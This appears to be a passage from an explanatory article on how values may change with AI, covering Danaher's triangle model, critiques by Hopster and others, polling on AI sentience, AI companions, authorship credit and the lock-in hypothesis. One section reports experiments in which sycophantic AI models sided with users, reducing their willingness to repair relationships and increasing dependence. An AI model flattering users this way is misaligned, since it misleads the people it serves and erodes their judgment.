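These are ideal types, simplified models that no real society matches exactly, and they leave out a good deal. For example, farming alone probably does not explain the gender inequality that Morris associates with it, given the contrast between plough and hoe societies.

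Danaher keeps ideal types but replaces energy with intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to solve problems across different environments. He does this because people need intelligence to capture energy. That is true, but it does not show that intelligence influences values more than energy does. People needed intelligence to invent farming, but the demands of farming may still have shaped their values more than intelligence did.

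The model is a triangle. One corner is a society that relies on individual intelligence. It favors tools and enhancements that make people more capable on their own, and its members value freedom, self-reliance and personal responsibility. The second corner is a society that relies on groups. It favors communication networks, and its members value cohesion, common ownership and the common good. The third corner is artificial intelligence. Danaher thinks societies have long balanced the first two and must now find a place for the third, so a real society would lie somewhere inside the triangle and hold a mixture of values.

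At the AI corner, machines do all the important mental work without human help. Human intelligence loses its value, and people simply benefit from what machines achieve. Machines provide material abundance, and people care about pleasure, games, recreation and idleness. Danaher compares this life to the film *WALL-E* and the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks. He assumes that humans would still be the main beings who count morally. A society could give machines that status instead, but he considers this less feasible in the short to medium term.

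Danaher admits that the model is too simple, relies on a single technological cause, and overlooks current moral disputes such as those over identity politics. He himself lists considering only one technological driver among the pitfalls researchers should avoid. "I'm not convinced that the proposed model is the correct model," he told Vilaça and Karasinski, adding that he cares more about the general inquiry. In a 2021 blog post also called *Axiological Futurism*, he recalled that he had written the article proposing the model more than two and a half years earlier and that four journals had rejected it.

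The triangle can also be difficult to use. In the interview, Danaher places the European Union closer to the individual corner and China slightly closer to the AI corner than the EU, because China uses AI for social control with fewer restrictions. He calls this a very simplistic reading. Social control has little to do with the leisure and idleness valued at the AI corner, and seems closer to the cohesion valued at the collective corner. A society's position may therefore depend on whether one looks at how much it uses AI or what its members value. Researchers would need to test the model's assumption that the two go together.

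Morris can compare his types with real foragers and farmers, but no society of Danaher's AI type has existed yet. Danaher therefore has to guess what people would value if machines did the work.

### Can anyone study future values?

Danaher largely accepts the objection that nobody can predict how values will change, because human history happens only once and people react to forecasts about themselves. He replies that the purpose is to prepare for a range of scenarios, not to predict which one will happen. This makes the project easier to defend but harder to test, because a wide enough range will include almost any outcome.

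*Predicting what future people value*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a version of the objection in which future values will either resemble ours or be impossible to predict, so studying them is a waste of time. The post replies that researchers have already made progress, such as Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom's work on how competition to colonize space might favor ruthless values over compassionate ones. When a reader asked what this work had achieved, the author conceded that it didn't count as successful prediction.

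A second objection is that people cannot think outside their own moral paradigm. Psychologists and philosophers have found that readers often struggle to accept a story's moral outlook when it conflicts with their own, a problem known as imaginative resistance. Danaher answers with Kuhn's point that a historian of science can understand what it was like to believe that the sun circles the earth without believing it. Historians and anthropologists do the same with unfamiliar moralities. People can also imagine extending values they already hold, for example by caring about robots as much as they care about humans.

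The comparison with history is limited because historians can check their picture of a past morality against letters, laws and other records, and no such records exist for the future. Extending present values to an extreme may also produce an exaggerated version of the present. Still, people can describe a future morality without sharing it, so the objection is a bigger problem for those who want to judge which future values would be better.

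Forecasts can also alter what they forecast. If someone describes a society without privacy, people may start to campaign for or against it. Danaher replies that every study of the future has this problem, and that seeing more possibilities may make people less hasty in judging them. The problem remains even if every such study shares it, but the reply does suggest that forecasters should publish several scenarios, since a single one could more easily become a goal for supporters or a target for opponents.

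### Realistic possibilities

The space of possible value systems is so large that it includes absurd ones, such as Danaher's example of a world in which the only good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. To exclude such cases, he starts from goods that philosophers already recognize, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship, beauty and health. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, objects that this list is too fixed. It omits sustainability, which people clearly articulated as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Old values can also change meaning. Privacy, for example, once concerned physical space and now largely concerns information.

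Hopster would limit the study to "realistic possibilities", meaning changes that, as far as anyone can judge, could develop from the present state of the world. A change needs some positive support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent, and not just consistency with existing knowledge. The knee-scratching world has neither kind of support, but there is precedent for a practice losing its moral importance, as happened with chastity and illegitimacy. Hopster also suggests asking what major problems societies will face, since moral norms often develop in response to such problems, and investigating whether moral disagreement is a reliable sign of coming change.

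This test is more demanding than Danaher's, but it may exclude too much. Hopster gives sustainability as an example of a new value, but a forecaster in 1900 might have left it out because they found neither a precedent nor a clear mechanism for it. The test is probably better at identifying changes that resemble past ones.

To guide decisions, Hopster would concentrate on realistic changes in values that carry serious moral risks, an approach modeled on climate science. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged a collapse of the Gulf Stream this century to be highly unlikely. Hopster thinks planners should consider it anyway, because it is realistic and would do great harm. Similarly, engineers could first ask which changes in values would make their design harmful, then check whether those changes are realistic, and if so make the design easy to adapt.

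In the short commentary *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, Lundgren (2023) proposes that the field focus on disagreements and on comparing axiologies. This would correct a weakness in the triangle, which gives each society one position even if its members disagree deeply about what matters.

### Responding to a revolution in advance

*The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (Danaher and Hopster, 2022) considers whether people should do anything now if another moral revolution is likely. Drawing on the philosophical literature, it classifies eight responses without defending any of them as correct. Some concern what people should do and others what they should believe, and they rest on different assumptions about ethics and the nature of morality. Which response is appropriate also depends heavily on how certain people are about the coming change.

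People who are confident about the direction of moral change, and welcome it, can try to act on it early. Danaher notes that American judges have decided some constitutional cases partly because they wanted to be on the "right side of history". Rice (2023), in the Washington University Law Review, criticizes the present Supreme Court for disclaiming any authority to anticipate what later generations will find outrageous, and argues that past failures can help judges see beyond the assumptions of their own time. Someone who expects the same change but believes that today's values are correct has reason to resist it. A forecast cannot show which of them is right, because a belief can become popular without being true.

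People have more reason to keep their options open when they do not know how values will change. Rini (2015) asks whether anyone would feel confident permanently setting people's moral attitudes toward media that will not be invented for a century. Rini also warns that those who benefit from existing power structures would probably control any technology for shaping future attitudes. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* makes a similar case against locking in present values by asking readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in theirs.

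Institutions can be more or less open in this way. Danaher told Vilaça and Karasinski that his work with Hopster compares the Irish constitution, which a simple majority of voters can amend, with the American one, which is very hard to change. Ireland can therefore adapt its constitution more easily when values change, but a majority could also more easily remove rights that a later generation might want back.

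## Whether AI is causing a moral revolution

In a 2020 keynote, *Robots and Moral Revolutions*, Danaher predicted that social robots will disrupt present-day morality, because much of it centers on agency and robots are not standard agents. A moral agent has duties and can be held responsible for failing to meet them. A moral patient is a being that others can harm or benefit. Most adults are both, but young children are only patients.

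Danaher explains the prediction more fully in a talk from the same year, *Robots, AI and the Moral Culture of Patiency* (2020). He thinks people in Western countries see one another mainly as agents, meaning equals who owe each other respect and hold each other to account. He is about 75 percent confident that this describes European countries. He expects AI to move these countries toward a culture of patiency, in which people think more about what happens to them and less about what they are responsible for.

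One reason is that people use machines for things they cannot or would rather not do themselves, so they act and decide less. People will also probably treat machines as agents of some kind, but not as equals with duties. Designers could try to build machines that support human agency and count as responsible, but Danaher suspects that such machines would lose many of their benefits. In the culture he expects, people would care more about maximizing benefit and less about accountability, avoid risk more, and look to technology for protection.

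In *The Robotic Disruption of Morality* (2019), Danaher describes how machines could weaken accountability. He draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory that morality began when early humans hunted together. Each hunter saw the other as someone like himself, who deserved a fair share and could be at fault. Danaher asks what happens if people's main partners are machines. He argues that little changes if people see the machines as tools, because they can still blame whoever uses them, or if they see the machines as having minds like their own. But if a machine seems to act independently without human beliefs and desires, he argues, people cannot sensibly trust, resent or blame it.

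A reader objected that humans have long worked with animals, which fall somewhere between tools and people. Danaher agreed that this might undermine his claim. But people rarely ask animals to do work that requires judgment, such as diagnosing a patient, so AI could still be more disruptive.

Danaher has also suggested that people may start to think of themselves as robot-like and judge themselves as they judge robots. In experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues, people expected robots to choose the greater good more readily than humans. Most such studies used imagined scenarios, so it is unclear whether people judge real machines the same way, and even less clear whether they would judge themselves that way.

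In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan replies to an earlier version of Danaher's argument. He says Danaher needs to show that people will mostly give in to the temptation to rely too much on AI in their personal lives. There is no good long-term evidence on this. Danaher calls his argument tentative and distinguishes a lasting moral culture from a moral mood, which is a short-lived fashion. Most evidence about AI covers only a few years, which makes it hard to tell the two apart.

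Applying Appiah's and Baker's theories to recent disputes about AI is an interpretation. Both men published their theories before chatbots were widely used, and neither has claimed that the theories apply to these disputes.

### The moral standing of AI systems

If people came to believe that AI systems matter morally, they would widen the circle of beings who count. This would probably happen through a change in perception, since a chatbot that talks about its feelings may change people's idea of what a machine is.

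The best evidence from repeated polling comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report its third wave, which 1,099 people answered in late 2024. Seventeen percent believed that sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings, already existed, 45 percent said it did not, and 38 percent were unsure. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in 2024.

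The belief that AI can feel does not seem to be spreading steadily. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of AIMS data in which about one in five adults thought some AI was sentient, slightly more than in late 2024. The analysis also found that 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, but people can support such rights without thinking any existing system qualifies. Support for a ban is also ambiguous, because people might want to spare AI from suffering or protect humans from AI.

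Pauketat and colleagues also asked the questions of 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where many researchers recruit participants. These people had more experience with AI but expressed less moral concern for it, and only 11 percent thought sentient AI existed. Differences in age, politics and experience explained little of the gap in moral concern. Studies that recruit only on such websites may therefore misrepresent public opinion.

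At least one company has adopted a rule about how people treat its AI. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the rule covers only extreme cases in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. Users may still vent frustration, write dark fiction and test the models. Claude can end an abusive conversation, which some versions could already do in August 2025. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also allows the company to suspend users who break its rules.

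The rule took effect on November 12, and Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends conversations, so there is no good evidence that the rule has changed how people behave. The rule also does not prove that Anthropic thinks Claude can suffer, since the company could have adopted it as a precaution.

Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and parts of nature, so lawmakers were not responding only to AI.

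Philosophers and others disagree about what would give an AI moral standing. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues for basing it on personhood instead of sentience. The best AI systems can reason, plan, cooperate and reflect on moral questions, so on this view people need not wait for scientists to agree on whether the systems feel anything. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre reply that personhood requires consciousness, which they think current neural networks are unlikely to have. They add that even a conscious AI would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because the leading systems increasingly work as swarms.

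In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue that no test can settle whether AI is conscious and that society should choose not to treat it as conscious. They fear that rights for AI would weaken human rights. If the law protected AI speech, for example, machines that write without limit could drown out people. This is a strong argument against giving AI the same speech rights as humans, but a weaker one against protecting it from cruelty, which would interfere much less with human rights. A society that chose to ignore the question of AI consciousness might also never find out if AI systems could suffer.

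In Baker's terms, supporters of AI welfare may have begun the first two steps of a moral revolution by developing and spreading concepts such as "model welfare". Anthropic's rule is a small example of the third step, in which new ideas enter social rules. But most Americans in the AIMS survey did not say that sentient AI exists, and the state laws reject AI personhood. The large share of unsure people fits Nickel and colleagues' idea of moral uncertainty better than it fits a revolution.

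### Companionship and advice

AI companions change whom or what people can form relationships with. Pauketat and colleagues found that 29 percent of American adults in a nationally representative sample from late 2024 had had a conversation with a robot or AI. This figure covers conversations of any kind, and it measures use, not moral approval. A teenager might talk to an AI companion every night and still be ashamed of it or think it a poor substitute for a friend. American researchers asked people for decades whether premarital sex was wrong, but there is no comparable record of attitudes toward AI companions.

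Evidence about loneliness is also hard to interpret. If people who use AI companions are lonelier than others, the AI may have made them lonelier, lonely people may be more likely to seek out AI, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both. A survey that compares users with non-users cannot show which of these explanations is right.

Experts disagree about how people should regard these relationships. *Social Robots and Society*, a chapter by members of ESDiT, describes a dispute over anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things. Some ethicists think that treating robots as if they had such qualities is a mistake that can lead to deception, while others find it useful or fitting. Lawmakers have mostly been concerned with safety. A 2025 California law, for example, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is an AI if they might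 otherwise take it for a person. The law does not recognize the relationship as a friendship. There is no good evidence that using companion chatbots has changed people's moral beliefs.

Advice may have a more direct effect on moral beliefs. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two controlled experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either tended to take their side or did not. Those whose model took their side became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

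The experiments are good evidence that AI advice can change how people judge their own conduct, at least for a short time. They do not show that people changed their moral standards. People may still believe that wrongdoers should apologize but no longer think that they themselves did anything wrong. The experiments also compared two styles of AI, so they do not show whether AI advice is worse than a loyal friend's.

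If such effects lasted, and companies kept flattering users because users like it, people might gradually expect fewer apologies from one another. Baker would call this moral drift, since nobody would have intended it. It would also fit Danaher's prediction that people will care less about accountability. So far, this is only a possibility.

### Credit for intellectual work

AI may also change how much people value human intellectual work. The clearest example is mathematics, where mathematicians and companies disagree about who should get credit for proofs found with AI. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

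If machines can prove difficult theorems, Appiah's theory suggests that a proof may no longer distinguish a great mathematician, much as a duel no longer distinguished a gentleman once tradesmen fought duels too. Mathematicians may then come to respect something else.

In other ways the theory fits poorly. Gentlemen gave up dueling because they cared what other gentlemen thought. An AI company may care less what mathematicians think, because a famous proof can impress customers and investors even if mathematicians disapprove. Gentlemen also largely agreed that only a gentleman could issue a proper challenge, whereas mathematicians and AI companies disagree about whether a machine can earn credit. Honor might still influence individual mathematicians, who depend on their colleagues for jobs and reputation.

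Danaher's idea of a non-standard agent explains more of the authorship dispute. Authors receive credit for a paper and answer for its mistakes. Claude can write a proof, but readers cannot hold it responsible as they would a human author. Naming the company as author gives readers someone to hold responsible but hides how much of the work a machine did.

It is unclear what most mathematicians believe about credit, because people who sign a declaration are not a representative sample, and there is no good survey of the whole profession. Institutions follow conflicting rules. The situation is close to technomoral disruption, since AI has undermined the assumption that a paper's authors did the work, and no new rule has replaced it. However, it concerns only one profession and a narrow part of morality.

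AI could also lower the standing of human judgment more gradually. People could hand over one task after another and lose the habit of deciding for themselves, without choosing to be governed by AI. Chan's objection applies here too, because nobody has shown that most people would hand over that much.

### Whether AI could freeze values

AI might also make values harder to change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop between people and language models. Models learn beliefs from human writing and repeat them to users. Users then express those beliefs in new writing that later models learn from. If the loop is strong enough, a belief could become permanently entrenched, which Qiu and colleagues call lock-in.

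In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, *N* agents try to estimate a quantity and update their beliefs as they learn from one another. Two numbers, λ₁ and λ₂, represent how much humans and AI trust each other. The result depends on whether (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of three values of this product. At 0.9, the group's beliefs converged on the truth. At 1.0, they still tended toward the truth, but the agents became overconfident. At 1.1, the group settled on a false answer every time.

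Above the threshold, agents hear their own opinions repeated back so often that they mistake the repetition for new evidence. A large group needs little trust to reach this point. With 101 agents, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models and studied records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. In those records, the diversity of ideas fell suddenly after OpenAI released new versions, and it stayed lower. We would expect this drop if the loop exists, but new versions attracting different users or being used for different tasks could also explain it. The records also can't establish that the loss is permanent.

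The model is harder still to apply to moral values. Its agents estimate something that has a correct answer, so researchers can tell when the group is wrong, but people do not agree on a similar check for moral beliefs. A loss of diversity is also not always a bad sign, because a successful moral revolution leaves most people in agreement too. Far fewer people defend slavery now than in 1700, and hardly anyone regards that as harmful lock-in.

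To distinguish lock-in from ordinary agreement, researchers would need to find out whether dissidents can still change people's minds. They could follow minority moral views over many years and compare how well those views spread among heavy and light users of AI. No good evidence of this kind exists yet.
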